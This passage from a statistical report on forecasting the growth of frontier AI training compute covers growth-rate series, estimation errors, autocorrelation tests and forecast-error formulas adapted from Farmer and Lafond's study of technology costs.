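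The 9.5-fold annual rate for notable language models is the least suitable for a long forecast, because language models started small and were catching up with the rest of the field. Once they reached the frontier, around mid-2020, growth in the training compute of the ten largest language models fell to about 5 times a year. One company's flagships can be just as misleading. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT models gave a rate of 10.9 times a year, with a wide interval of 4 to 63 because there were only five models. Training compute then fell with GPT-5 because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training for a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

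The largest run is the natural series for forecasting when some run will reach a given level of compute, but it is also the noisiest. Sevilla and colleagues cautioned against fitting trends to record-setting models because outliers dominate them. The estimated growth rate also depends heavily on the starting record. GPT-3 took nearly three times the compute of the next-largest language model at the time and nine times that of the third-largest. Starting from GPT-3 probably explains part of the gap between the 3.6-fold growth of the largest run since 2020 and the 5-fold growth of the top five.

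Training compute for the top five models can't grow faster than for the largest run forever, since the top five can't overtake the largest run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that the number of models within an order of magnitude of the largest run would stay at about 14 to 16 in the coming years. If so, the top five, the top ten and the largest run will all grow at about the same rate over the long term.

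The slow growth since 2023 might also reflect a temporary pause. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), Epoch's Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and the company also needed chips for experiments and for serving users. Reasoning training offered similar gains for much less compute. Josh You expected the first pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP in 2027. GPT-6 Astra came close to that amount in 2026, but its figure covers all of its training, not only pretraining. Three years of data can't show whether the slowdown is temporary.

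### Checking the rates against later models

Epoch AI also tested its rates by starting from GPT-3, at 3×10^23 FLOP in May 2020, and projecting forward to models that already existed. Growth of 4 times a year gives 1×10^25 FLOP by the release of GPT-4 and 4×10^25 by the release of Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023. Growth of 5 times a year gives 3×10^25 and 8×10^25. These projections were close to Epoch's estimates for the two models, 2×10^25 and 5×10^25.

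The rates in this test came partly from data on GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so it wasn't a true hindcast. Using only data from before GPT-3's release, Epoch found that training compute grew by a factor of 3.2 a year for notable models and 6.9 for the top ten. Those rates would have put GPT-4 between 8×10^24 and 7×10^25 FLOP, and Gemini Ultra between 2×10^25 and 3×10^26. Each range contains the later estimate for that model, but both are wide for forecasts of about three years. Over 25 years, the same two rates give 12.6 and 21 orders of magnitude of growth.

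GPT-6 Astra was not in the 2024 data, so it is a fairer test. Extrapolating from GPT-3 to September 2026 gives 1.9×10^27 FLOP at growth of 4 times a year and 7.8×10^27 FLOP at 5 times a year. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is half the lower figure and about an eighth of the higher one. Errors in the compute estimates could explain the gap from the lower figure. Both gaps would be smaller if an unknown larger run exists.

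### Missing models and errors in the estimates

Many of the newest leading models have no compute figure. If developers don't disclose compute for their largest runs, the data understate recent growth. But a leading model with no figure isn't necessarily large. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, for example, used too little compute to rank in the top five.

The way models are selected can also distort the trend, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* lists selection effects in Epoch AI's database among its limitations. New models haven't had time to collect citations, so Sevilla and colleagues used their judgment to choose systems from 2020 onward. Epoch now also counts a model as notable if it cost over a million dollars to develop. Few early models cost that much, so the rule mostly adds recent models with high compute and may steepen the trend.

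Some entries largely repeat others. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that when one model builds on another, the database includes the earlier model's compute in the later model's total. Google's PaLM and three models derived from it, Minerva, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM, therefore all appear at 2.5 to 2.7×10^24 FLOP. An analyst who treats these four entries as independent observations, when they mostly reflect one big training run, will get an interval that is too narrow.

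Random errors in the compute estimates add scatter but don't, on average, bias the measured growth rate, whereas an average error that changes over time does. Estimates based on benchmark scores could introduce such an error because they tend to be too high for efficient developers. If the average overestimate had grown steadily from zero in 2020 to a factor of 3 in 2026, it would add about 0.08 OOM a year to measured growth, or 2 OOM over a 25-year forecast. Sevilla and colleagues allowed for error by multiplying each estimate by a random factor between 1/2 and 2, which accounts for independent errors but not for a shared drift.

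Over short periods, even random errors can be as large as the growth rate. Between Grok 3 in February 2025 and GPT-6 Astra, record training compute rose by 0.27 OOM a year. If both compute estimates have an error of 0.3 OOM, the standard error of that rate is also 0.27 OOM a year. The estimate for GPT-4 is even less reliable, because Epoch AI grades it as speculative, the lowest grade.

Older figures can be just as uncertain. The 2016 record in the earlier check is GNMT, Google's translation system. OpenAI's estimate for it is nearly the same as Epoch's and includes a multiplier of about 32, a compromise between 10 and 100, to allow for the production version's larger training set. The comparison doesn't depend on this estimate. With the previous record holder, AlphaGo Lee, as the dividing point, growth is 0.85 OOM a year before and 0.54 after.

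### Growth in chip sales

Chip sales offer a separate check on the growth rate, since the supply of chips limits training compute. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. These rates are 0.40 and 0.78 OOM a year, which give 10 and 19.5 OOM over 25 years. The lower rate equals the running example's drift.

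Here too the result depends on the period and what the analyst counts. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson estimated that total available capacity, as opposed to new sales, has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth in sales may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the evidence isn't statistically significant and the apparent slowdown could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

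If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and new chip capacity grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of that capacity doubles every year. A share of 1% would reach 100% in under seven years. Developers can delay this by training for longer or by buying a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These options run out well before 25 years. For the later part of a long forecast, a central drift of 0.40 OOM a year is therefore easier to defend than 0.70, even without an explicit ceiling in the model.

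### A procedure for setting the drift

1. Choose the series before calculating its growth rate. Otherwise it is tempting to choose the series that gives the expected answer.

2. Fit the same model from several start dates and report every result. Since 2010, the frontier series suitable for a long forecast give between 0.47 and 0.72 OOM a year, or 12 to 18 OOM over 25 years. At least one window should include the years before 2010, because the slow rate of that period shows what can happen without rapid growth in spending.

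3. Repeat each fit without its most influential models, and again with the least reliable estimates moved to the ends of their error ranges. If one system changes the rate by 0.1 OOM a year, as the AlphaGo systems did, the reported range should include both results.

4. Test for breaks against a realistic alternative. Simulate many histories with one constant drift, lasting yearly shocks and errors in the compute estimates. Then search each for its best break date, exactly as in the real data. The slowdown is good evidence of a change only if few simulated histories contain one as large. The simulation should also include any tendency for fast years to follow fast years, since that makes false breaks more common.

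5. Look for a reason behind each break. The change around 2010 came with much higher spending, so the forecaster can ask how long spending can keep rising. The cause of the 2018 slowdown is less clear, which makes it harder to judge whether the slower rate will last.

6. Don't use the regression's interval as the forecast's interval. In the 2024 study, a typical notable model was about 1.8 OOM from the fitted line, a factor of more than 60, yet the interval for growth was only 3.7 to 4.6 times a year. With 333 models, the errors largely average out. But the interval describes the slope of one line through past data, on the assumption that a single line is the right description. For the top ten the interval is about 0.03 OOM a year either way. If growth is instead a random walk with a volatility of 0.2, 14 years of data determine the drift only to within 0.09 OOM, and neither figure allows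 for another change like the one around 2010.

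## Testing whether one year's growth predicts the next

The formula s√T for the spread of a forecast assumes that growth in different years is independent, so past growth wouldn't help predict next year's. The most important way this assumption can fail is through autocorrelation, the correlation between growth in one year and growth a fixed number of years earlier. It ranges from −1 to 1, and is positive if fast years tend to follow fast years and negative if they tend to follow slow ones.

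Zero autocorrelation is weaker than independence. For example, growth could vary widely for several years and then hardly at all, while the direction of each change stayed unpredictable. Autocorrelation would be zero, but a forecaster could still use past years to judge how much variation to expect. For a given volatility, the standard deviation of total growth depends only on autocorrelation, while other kinds of dependence mostly affect the tails of its distribution.

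### How correlation widens the forecast

When the years aren't independent, the variance of total growth also includes twice the covariance (the average product of two years' departures from the drift) for every pair of years. If r1 is the autocorrelation at one year, r2 at two years and so on, then over T years

- variance of total growth = s² × [T + 2(T − 1)r1 + 2(T − 2)r2 + … + 2r(T−1)]

A 25-year forecast has 25 variances but 300 pairs of years, so small correlations add up. If every pair had a correlation of 0.1, the pairs would add 60 to the 25 in the brackets, and the standard deviation in the running example would rise from 1.0 to 1.8 OOM.

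Correlations usually fade with time, and the simplest model in which they do is a first-order autoregression. Each year's growth keeps a fixed fraction φ of the previous year's departure from the drift and adds a new random shock:

- growth this year = m + φ × (growth last year − m) + shock

Autocorrelation is then φ at one year, φ² at two years and φ³ at three. Substituting these values into the general formula gives

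- variance of total growth = s² × [T(1 + φ)/(1 − φ) − 2φ(1 − φ^T)/(1 − φ)²]

With φ = 0.8 and T = 25, the first term in the brackets is 225 and the second is 39.8, which leaves 185.2. Multiplying by 0.2² gives a variance of 7.4, so the standard deviation is 2.7 OOM.

| Year-to-year correlation | SD of 25-year gain (OOM) | 95th percentile ÷ median |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.6 | 9 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 44 |
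| 0.2 | 1.2 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 590 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 30,000 |
| 0.9 | 3.5 | 590,000 |

The drift is 0.4 and the volatility is 0.2 in every row, so growth in any single year has the same distribution. The spread differs because φ sets how much of a shock to one year's growth carries over to the next. With φ = 0.8, an unexpected 0.1 OOM of growth this year adds another 0.08 next year and 0.064 the year after, and eventually raises compute by 0.5 OOM in total. In a random walk with independent growth, the same shock would raise compute by only 0.1 OOM.

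At a correlation of 0.8, the 90% range for the total gain is 5.5 to 14.5 OOM, or an average of 0.22 to 0.58 OOM a year. The mean is about 340 million times the median, so it is useless as a summary.

The formula treats the first year's growth as a random draw, but a forecaster who knows the latest year's growth can do slightly better. If it was 0.6 OOM, one standard deviation above the drift, the 25-year median rises by 0.8 OOM, a factor of about 6. The standard deviation falls only from 2.7 to 2.6, because most of the uncertainty comes from shocks that haven't happened yet.

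### Reasons for fast years to follow fast years

Large data centers take years to build. According to Epoch AI's data on the largest sites, Meta's Hyperion had no working capacity in December 2024 and is projected to have the equivalent of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips in January 2028. One decision to build can therefore affect compute growth in several later years. The OpenAI-led Stargate project is a multi-year, $500 billion program, and Epoch AI judges in *OpenAI Stargate* that there is enough time to finish it by 2029. But such plans can change. OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at the Abilene site after construction had begun, and the town of Lordstown has banned future data centers.

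Chip generations have a similar effect over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. Growth stays higher while customers switch to the new generation, then loses that boost.

Investment booms can last longer than either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and that the company committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. The slowdown after a boom could last just as long. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that, as of June 2026, the capital spending of five large technology companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the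 third quarter. Spending beyond that point depends on cash reserves or outside finance, and if lenders pulled back, growth would probably be slow for more than one year.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists the most credible reasons for compute to depart from its trend: changes in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and substantial automation of AI research. Few of these would begin and end within a year, which is a reason to expect one year's growth to correlate positively with the next year's, regardless of construction schedules.

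### Reasons for fast years to follow slow ones

The size of the largest training run can change much faster than the stock of chips. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. A developer that usually spends 10% of this budget on its final run could double the run's size by spending 20% once, without buying more chips. That would add 0.3 OOM to growth in one year, and returning to 10% would subtract the same amount in the next.

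Something like this happened when OpenAI followed GPT-4.5 with GPT-5, and Epoch AI expected training compute to return to its earlier growth trend afterward. OpenAI's capacity grew by 0.57 OOM in 2024 and 0.65 in 2025, while the largest run published anywhere shrank by 0.12 OOM in 2024 and grew by 1.12 in 2025. Capacity growth was much steadier over these two years, but two years of data from one company aren't enough to establish that it is generally smooth.

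Errors in the compute estimates also create negative correlation between one year's growth and the next. If an estimate for one year is too high, measured growth is too high that year and too low the next. Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The page reporting this test lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10^25 FLOP, whereas Epoch's table of notable models lists it at 2.1×10^26, more than three times as much.

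Suppose true growth is independent from year to year with a volatility of 0.2 OOM, and each year's compute figure has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM. Two successive measured changes share the middle year's error, which raises one and lowers the other by the same amount, so their covariance is −0.3², or −0.09. The variance of each change is 0.2² + 2 × 0.3², or 0.22, so the measured autocorrelation is −0.41 even though the true autocorrelation is zero.

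Errors of this size can hide a strong positive correlation. If the true autocorrelation were 0.8, the measured covariance would be 0.8 × 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.058, and the measured autocorrelation would be −0.26. A forecaster who used that figure without correcting for the errors would choose a 25-year spread of less than 1 OOM instead of the correct 2.7.

### False correlation from yearly averages

Averaging within each year has the opposite effect. Suppose compute follows a random walk and jumps at the start of July 2024. The jump raises the 2024 average by half its size and the 2025 average by its full size. Half of the jump appears as growth in 2024 and half as growth in 2025, so growth in the two years looks correlated even though there was only one shock.

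Working (1960), in *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages*, worked out how large this correlation is for a random walk. If each yearly figure averages k evenly spaced observations, the correlation between successive changes is

- (k² − 1) ÷ [2(2k² + 1)]

When each annual figure is the average of k evenly spaced observations of a random walk, the correlation between one year's growth and the next is 0.17 for k = 2 and 0.247 for k = 12, and it approaches 0.25 as k increases. Correlations at longer lags are zero. Averaging also reduces measured volatility by up to 18%.

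Over a long horizon, the two distortions offset each other. A forecast that uses the measured volatility and assumes independence is about 18% too narrow in OOM. A 25-year forecast that puts the same volatility and a correlation of 0.25 into the autoregressive formula is about 4% too wide. The greater risk is taking the 0.25 as evidence that growth is persistent and then combining it with a volatility from another source.

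Teaching notes from San José State University recommend that statistical analyses use values from a fixed point in each interval, such as its end or midpoint, instead of interval averages. For training compute, that could mean the largest run to date on December 31 of each year. The average log compute of all models released in a year would be a poor choice for this test.

### Lasting shocks and temporary ones

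Farmer and Lafond's trend-line model is trend-stationary, meaning that its shocks are temporary. After a year of slow growth, it predicts unusually fast growth until compute returns to the trend line, whereas a random walk model predicts growth at the usual rate from the lower level.

If deviations from the line are independent from year to year, growth has an autocorrelation of −0.5 at a lag of one year and zero at longer lags, because each deviation is added to one year's growth and subtracted from the next year's. If yearly growth varies as much as in the running example, the standard deviation of the gain is 0.2 OOM at every horizon, compared with 1.0 for the random walk after 25 years. This comparison assumes that the forecaster knows the slope of the line, but error in the slope would usually be the main source of uncertainty in a long trend-line forecast.

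Compute might also return to the trend line slowly. Suppose a fifth of any deviation disappears each year, so half remains after about three years. Growth then has an autocorrelation of only −0.1 at one year, and the standard deviation of the 25-year gain is 0.45 OOM. This is less than half the random walk's standard deviation, even though the one-year correlation looks negligible, because the small negative correlations continue at every lag.

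In a current example of a trend-line forecast, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of record data center capacity at ten dates between August 2024 and May 2026, which gave growth of 3.3 times a year. It expected SpaceX's Colossus 2 to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026, and no site to be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. The fitted line reaches about 3.9 million by the end of September 2027. Epoch AI nevertheless predicted a "reversion to trend" around the end of 2027, when Hyperion and another very large site are due to open.

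Under a random walk fitted to the same record, the 2027 shortfall would be permanent. Epoch has good reason to expect some catching up, because the sites are already under construction, though even with Hyperion open the projected record is about 30% below the line. Epoch's knowledge of these sites comes from permits and satellite images and covers only the next year or two, so it is weak evidence that compute would return to the same line after a setback in 2040.

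Training compute is probably subject to both lasting and temporary shocks. A random walk, perhaps with positively correlated growth, is a reasonable model for the capacity developers have built. The share of that capacity used for one run and the error in the compute estimate can both reverse within a year. Lasting shocks matter far more for a 25-year forecast, but temporary ones can dominate the yearly data.

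### How the two tests work

The autocorrelation estimate takes five steps:

1. Take the logarithm of compute for each year and subtract successive values to get n yearly changes.
2. Subtract the average change from each one to get its departure.
3. Multiply each departure by the one before it and add up the n − 1 products.
4. Divide by the sum of all n squared departures.
5. Compare the result with ±1.96/√n. If the years are independent, about 95% of estimates fall within this band.

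The variance-ratio test compares the variance of growth over several years with the variance of growth over one year. If each year's growth is independent of the others, the variance of two-year growth should be twice that of one-year growth, and the variance of five-year growth should be five times as large.

1. Calculate the variance of the yearly changes.
2. Choose a span of q years, calculate growth over every such span, including overlapping ones, and find its variance around q times the average yearly change.
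3. Divide this by q times the one-year variance.

If growth is independent from year to year, the ratio is 1. A higher ratio means that fast years tend to cluster, and a lower ratio means that fast and slow years partly cancel. The ratio for two-year spans is roughly 1 plus the one-year autocorrelation, and ratios for longer spans also depend on correlations at longer lags. The test is closely related to the forecast because the standard deviation of T-year growth is s√T times the square root of the T-year ratio. For φ = 0.8, the 25-year ratio is 7.4.

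If the years are independent, the ratio has a standard error of about √[2(2q − 1)(q − 1) ÷ 3qn]. The usual calculation adjusts the variance in step 2 because the spans overlap and the average is estimated from the same data. With 16 changes and two-year spans, it divides the sum of squares by 13.1 instead of 15.

Lo and MacKinlay (1988), in *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks*, applied the test to weekly US stock returns from 1962 to 1985 and strongly rejected the random walk. They also found that the rejection did not support a model in which prices return to a mean. A ratio different from 1 shows that something is wrong with the independent model but does not identify the problem.

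*The Size and Power of the Variance Ratio Test in Finite Samples* (Lo and MacKinlay, 1988) reports simulations in which the variance ratio test was more reliable than two common alternatives when volatility changed over time. The simulations covered three departures from a random walk, all plausible for training compute: a series that returns to a fixed level, a random walk with temporary deviations added, and a series whose growth follows an autoregression. With a suitable time interval, the variance ratio test was as good as the other tests at detecting the first and better at detecting the other two. It is therefore a good choice for this question, but it can't make up for a short record.

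### Results for the largest run of each year

Epoch AI's table of notable models provides the largest training run published in each year from 2010 to 2025. Adding GPT-6 Astra for 2026 gives 16 yearly changes.

| Year | Largest run | FLOP | Growth (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | RNN LM | 5.4×10^16 | |
| 2011 | CNN Committee | 5.2×10^16 | −0.02 |
| 2012 | Unsupervised High-level Feature Learner | 6.0×10^17 | 1.06 |
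| 2013 | DistBelief NNLM | 2.6×10^18 | 0.64 |
| 2014 | SNM-skip | 3.0×10^20 | 2.06 |
| 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | 3.8×10^20 | 0.10 |
| 2016 | GNMT | 6.6×10^21 | 1.24 |
| 2017 | JFT | 8.4×10^20 | −0.90 |
| 2018 | ResNeXt-101 32x48d | 8.7×10^21 | 1.02 |
| 2019 | AlphaStar | 1.1×10^23 | 1.10 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 3.1×10^23 | 0.45 |
| 2021 | FLAN 137B | 2.0×10^24 | 0.81 |
| 2022 | Minerva | 2.7×10^24 | 0.13 |
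| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0×10^25 | 1.27 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8×10^25 | −0.12 |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | 5.0×10^26 | 1.12 |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 9.4×10^26 | 0.27 |

The average change is 0.64 OOM and the standard deviation is 0.71, more than three times the volatility in the running example. The squared departures from the average sum to 7.65 and the products of neighboring departures sum to −4.23, so the autocorrelation is −0.55, just outside the 95% band of ±0.49. The two-year variance ratio is 0.47, about 2.1 standard errors below 1. The five-year ratio is 0.30, but with a standard error of 0.55 it is only 1.3 standard errors below 1.

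The negative autocorrelation doesn't depend much on the choice of measure or data. Using the largest run to date at the end of each year, which can't fall, gives −0.53. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*, which predates the revision of the AlphaGo estimates, put AlphaGo Zero above 10^23 FLOP. Setting its compute to exactly 10^23 changes growth in 2017 from −0.90 to 1.18 OOM and growth in 2018 from 1.02 to −1.06, yet the autocorrelation is still −0.51. An unusually high or low figure for one year tends to lower the autocorrelation whether or not the figure is correct. The ten changes since 2016 give −0.45, well within their wider band of ±0.62.

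These results are evidence against a model in which growth is independent from year to year and all of the measured variation is real and lasting. That model would give a 25-year standard deviation of 3.6 OOM. But several other models fit about equally well. Each model in the table below has the same measured volatility, 0.71. In the two mixed models, the lasting part of growth has a volatility of 0.2, and each year's figure also has a temporary deviation of about 0.5 OOM.

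| Model | Autocorrelation | Two-year ratio | Five-year ratio | SD of 25-year gain (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured in the data | −0.55 | 0.47 | 0.30 | |
| Independent growth, all lasting | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Trend line with independent deviations | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Independent growth plus temporary deviations | −0.46 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 1.1 |
| Growth correlated at 0.8 plus temporary deviations | −0.40 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 2.8 |

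The last column assumes that the temporary deviations are real changes in run size and that the forecast starts from the underlying level. The last three models are all within one standard error of the data on every measure, but their 95th percentiles are about 7, 70 and 35,000 times the median.

A few more years of data wouldn't show whether one year's growth predicts the next. Even if the compute figures were exact, a forecaster would need about 30 yearly changes for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, about 200 for a correlation of 0.2, and almost 800 for the correlation of −0.1 that goes with a slow return to trend. Quarterly figures would provide more observations, but 16 years would still contain only a few investment booms or chip generations. Adding the decades before 2010 would lengthen the record, but the drift changed around that year, and that change by itself makes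 growth look persistent.

The correlation therefore has to be chosen mainly by considering what is likely to cause it. At φ = 0.5, an eighth of a departure from the drift is left after three years, which is about how long the largest data centers take to build. At φ = 0.8, about half is left after three years and a tenth after ten, which would require a slower cause, such as an investment boom lasting most of a decade. For the lasting part of growth, 0.5 is a reasonable central assumption, with 0 and 0.8 as alternatives to run alongside it. The volatility should also describe only the lasting part. Combining the measured volatility of 0.71 with a correlation of 0.5 would count the temporary deviations as permanent and give a 25-year standard deviation of 6 OOM.

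## Allowing for error in the average growth rate

If a forecaster projects growth of 0.40 OOM a year and the true drift is 0.45, the projection falls behind by 0.05 OOM every year. It is 0.5 OOM too low after ten years and 1.25 OOM, or a factor of about 18, too low after 25. The effect of a drift error grows in proportion to T, while the standard deviation of the sum of independent yearly shocks grows in proportion to √T, so over 25 years the first grows 25-fold and the second fivefold.

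Forecasters usually estimate the drift by averaging past growth. If each year's growth is independent of the others, that average has a standard error of s/√n, where n is the number of yearly changes in the record. With a volatility of 0.2 OOM and the 16 changes between 2010 and 2026, the standard error is 0.05 OOM a year, so a mistake like the one above would be typical.

| Horizon (years) | SD from yearly shocks (OOM) | SD from drift error (OOM) | Combined SD (OOM) |
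|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.60 |
| 50 | 1.41 | 2.50 | 2.87 |

The two sources of error contribute equally to the variance when the forecast horizon is as long as the record. Ignoring the drift error makes little difference in a five-year forecast, but at 25 years that error accounts for 61% of the variance.

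### The formula for forecast error

The combined column comes from a formula that Farmer and Lafond used in their study of technology costs. They modeled each cost as a geometric random walk, which means that its logarithm follows a random walk with drift. The derivation is short:

1. The forecast is the current log value plus T times the estimated drift.
2. The outcome is the current log value plus T times the true drift, plus T future shocks.
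3. The forecast error is therefore T times the error in the drift, plus the sum of the future shocks.

The error in the drift comes entirely from past shocks, which are independent of future ones, so the two variances add. The estimated drift has a variance of s²/n, and multiplying the drift by T multiplies its variance by T². The future shocks contribute s²T. The result is

- variance of forecast error = s² × (T + T²/n)

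Farmer and Lafond write the horizon as τ and the number of yearly changes as m, so the factor in brackets becomes τ + τ²/m.

In the running example, 16 changes give a factor of 25 + 625/16, or 64.1, and a standard deviation of 0.2 × √64.1 = 1.6 OOM. A forecaster who uses only data since 2020 has six changes, which raises the factor to 129.2 and the standard deviation to 2.3 OOM. More data reduces the standard deviation slowly, and getting it down to 1.1 OOM would take about 120 years of growth at an unchanged drift.

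When a forecaster averages yearly changes in log compute, every value except the first and last cancels out. If growth is a random walk, the years in between add no information about the drift, so two data points are enough to estimate the growth of the largest run. But the forecast is then sensitive to errors in those two figures. Overestimating the latest run raises both the starting point and the estimated drift. If each figure has an error of 0.3 OOM, the standard deviation for the running example rises from 1.6 to 1.8 OOM.

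The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows the volatility. If the forecaster estimates it from the same n changes, the estimate may be too low, which would make the forecast range too narrow. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by replacing the normal distribution with a Student t distribution, which has heavier tails. It has n − 1 degrees of freedom and approaches the normal as n grows. Estimating the volatility also multiplies the expected squared error by (n − 1)/(n − 3).

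With 16 changes, treating 0.2 as an estimate makes little difference. The 90% range widens from 2.6 to 2.8 OOM either side of the median, and the standard deviation rises from 1.6 to 1.7. With six changes, the range widens from 3.7 to 4.6 OOM either side, and the standard deviation rises from 2.3 to 2.9.

If log compute has a Student t distribution, forecasters also can't report a mean, though the percentiles are still finite. The mean is infinite because compute rises exponentially along the tail, while the probability falls only as a power of log compute. With a known volatility, mean compute is about 900 times the median if the drift is estimated from 16 changes, and 14 times the median if the drift is known too.

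### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts, which are forecasts made from a past date using only earlier data and then compared with what happened. They started with cost records for 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each possible starting year, they estimated the drift and volatility from the previous five yearly changes and forecast every later year in the record. This gave 6,391 forecasts with horizons of up to 20 years.

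Forecast errors are usually much larger for DNA sequencing than for milk, so raw errors aren't comparable. Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility and by the square root of the factor in the formula. If the model is right, the rescaled errors should follow the same Student t distribution for every technology and horizon, so they could test all the forecasts together.

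Many of the forecasts overlapped, so their errors weren't independent. To allow for this, the researchers simulated cost histories with the same lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real ones, ran the same hindcasts on them and checked whether the real errors fell within the simulated range.

Errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but they were too large at every horizon. The average squared error was about twice what independent growth would produce, and the tests strongly rejected zero autocorrelation. Farmer and Lafond therefore added a term that carries part of each year's shock into the next year:

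- growth this year = drift + new shock + θ × last year's shock

A θ of 0.63 matched the size of the errors at nearly all horizons, and the resulting distribution passed the tests. This value implies a correlation of θ/(1 + θ²), or 0.45, between one year's growth and the next, and no correlation between years further apart. With this θ and 16 years of data, the standard deviation in the running example is 2.2 OOM instead of 1.6.

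The correlation of 0.45 for costs is less certain. When Farmer and Lafond estimated θ directly from each technology's record and left out eight unreliable estimates, the average was only 0.27, which implies a correlation of 0.25. Working's result gives the same correlation for a random walk measured in yearly averages, and many of the cost records are yearly averages. The direct estimates are therefore consistent with no real persistence.

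The higher value, 0.63, comes from the size of the forecast errors, so it would also reflect anything else that makes forecasts worse, such as a drift that changes over time. It is therefore a reasonable allowance for the size of the errors in such forecasts, but poor evidence that one year's growth predicts the next. Accounting for the correlation improved the forecasts themselves by only a few percent.

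Forecast errors fell as the researchers used more years of data, up to the 16-year maximum in their main test, roughly as they would if each technology's drift were stable. The yearly shocks showed little sign of heavy tails. At long horizons, costs fell slightly more slowly than predicted. This bias was statistically significant only at horizons beyond 11 years, where fewer technologies had records long enough to test.

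The selection of technologies may introduce a larger bias. Farmer and Lafond kept only those that improved significantly over their whole record, so they were less likely to include one that improved quickly for a while and then stalled. A forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to leave out. Farmer and Lafond found similar results after removing half of the 53 technologies they kept at random, but that check can't show how including the 13 they excluded would have changed the results.

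A later study extended the method to experience curves, which relate cost to cumulative production instead of time. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested 51 technologies and found that the two approaches had similar errors, because cumulative production tends to grow at a steady exponential rate. They also gave a simpler approximation for long horizons and long records:

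- variance of forecast error ≈ s² × (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²) × (T + T²/n)

For the running example with θ = 0.63, this gives 2.2 OOM, almost the same as the exact formula's result. But Lafond and colleagues used a θ of 0.19, the average of their direct estimates, which lowers the result to 1.9 OOM. Choosing θ to match the forecast errors suggested about 0.4, and the best value changed with the length of the record and the maximum horizon. They took this as a sign that the technologies' behavior had changed over time or that the model was wrong in some other way.

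### Whether the results apply to training compute

Most of the 53 technologies are chemicals, and 48 of the 53 improved by about 0.05 OOM a year or less. The fastest, DNA sequencing, improved by 0.36 OOM a year, which is slower than the running example's 0.4. Applying the formula to training compute therefore extrapolates beyond the data.

The extrapolation matters because faster-improving technologies were also more volatile. Farmer and Lafond fitted this relationship with both a straight line and a power law. For a technology improving by 0.4 OOM a year, the straight line implies a volatility of 0.31 OOM and the power law implies 0.21. The running example uses 0.2, which is close to the lower figure. With a volatility of 0.31 and 16 years of data, the standard deviation of a 25-year forecast would be 2.5 OOM even if the years were independent. Farmer and Lafond knew of no prior reason to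 expect volatility to rise with the rate of improvement, but they suggested that faster improvement might amplify fluctuations or that investors might accept more risk for faster progress.

A bigger difference is that the study covers unit costs, whereas training compute also depends on how much developers decide to spend. A chemical's unit cost falls as producers find cheaper methods, which they rarely forget, but a company can halve the budget for its next training run. Farmer and Lafond's exploratory work suggested that production is more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth, and training compute resembles production in this respect.

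Research on how technologies spread supports the distinction. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford thesis, Wagenvoort (2026) compiled 120 historical growth trajectories and found that they tended to follow asymmetric S-curves, in which growth eventually slows. A random walk with constant drift does not include this slowdown. However, in *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues (2024) found that many recent models, including several S-curve models, were unreliable because their developers had not tested them properly. Some of these models underestimated the future deployment of solar panels.

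The cost results apply more directly to one component of training compute, the price of computation. Chip performance per dollar has been improving by about 0.17 OOM a year, slightly slower than the computer hardware in the study, where DRAM improved by 0.19 OOM a year, transistors by 0.22 and hard disks by 0.25. At a rate of 0.17 OOM a year, the two fitted relationships imply a volatility of 0.11 to 0.14 OOM. With 16 years of data and a θ of 0.63, the 25-year standard deviation for this component is 1.2 to 1.5 OOM.

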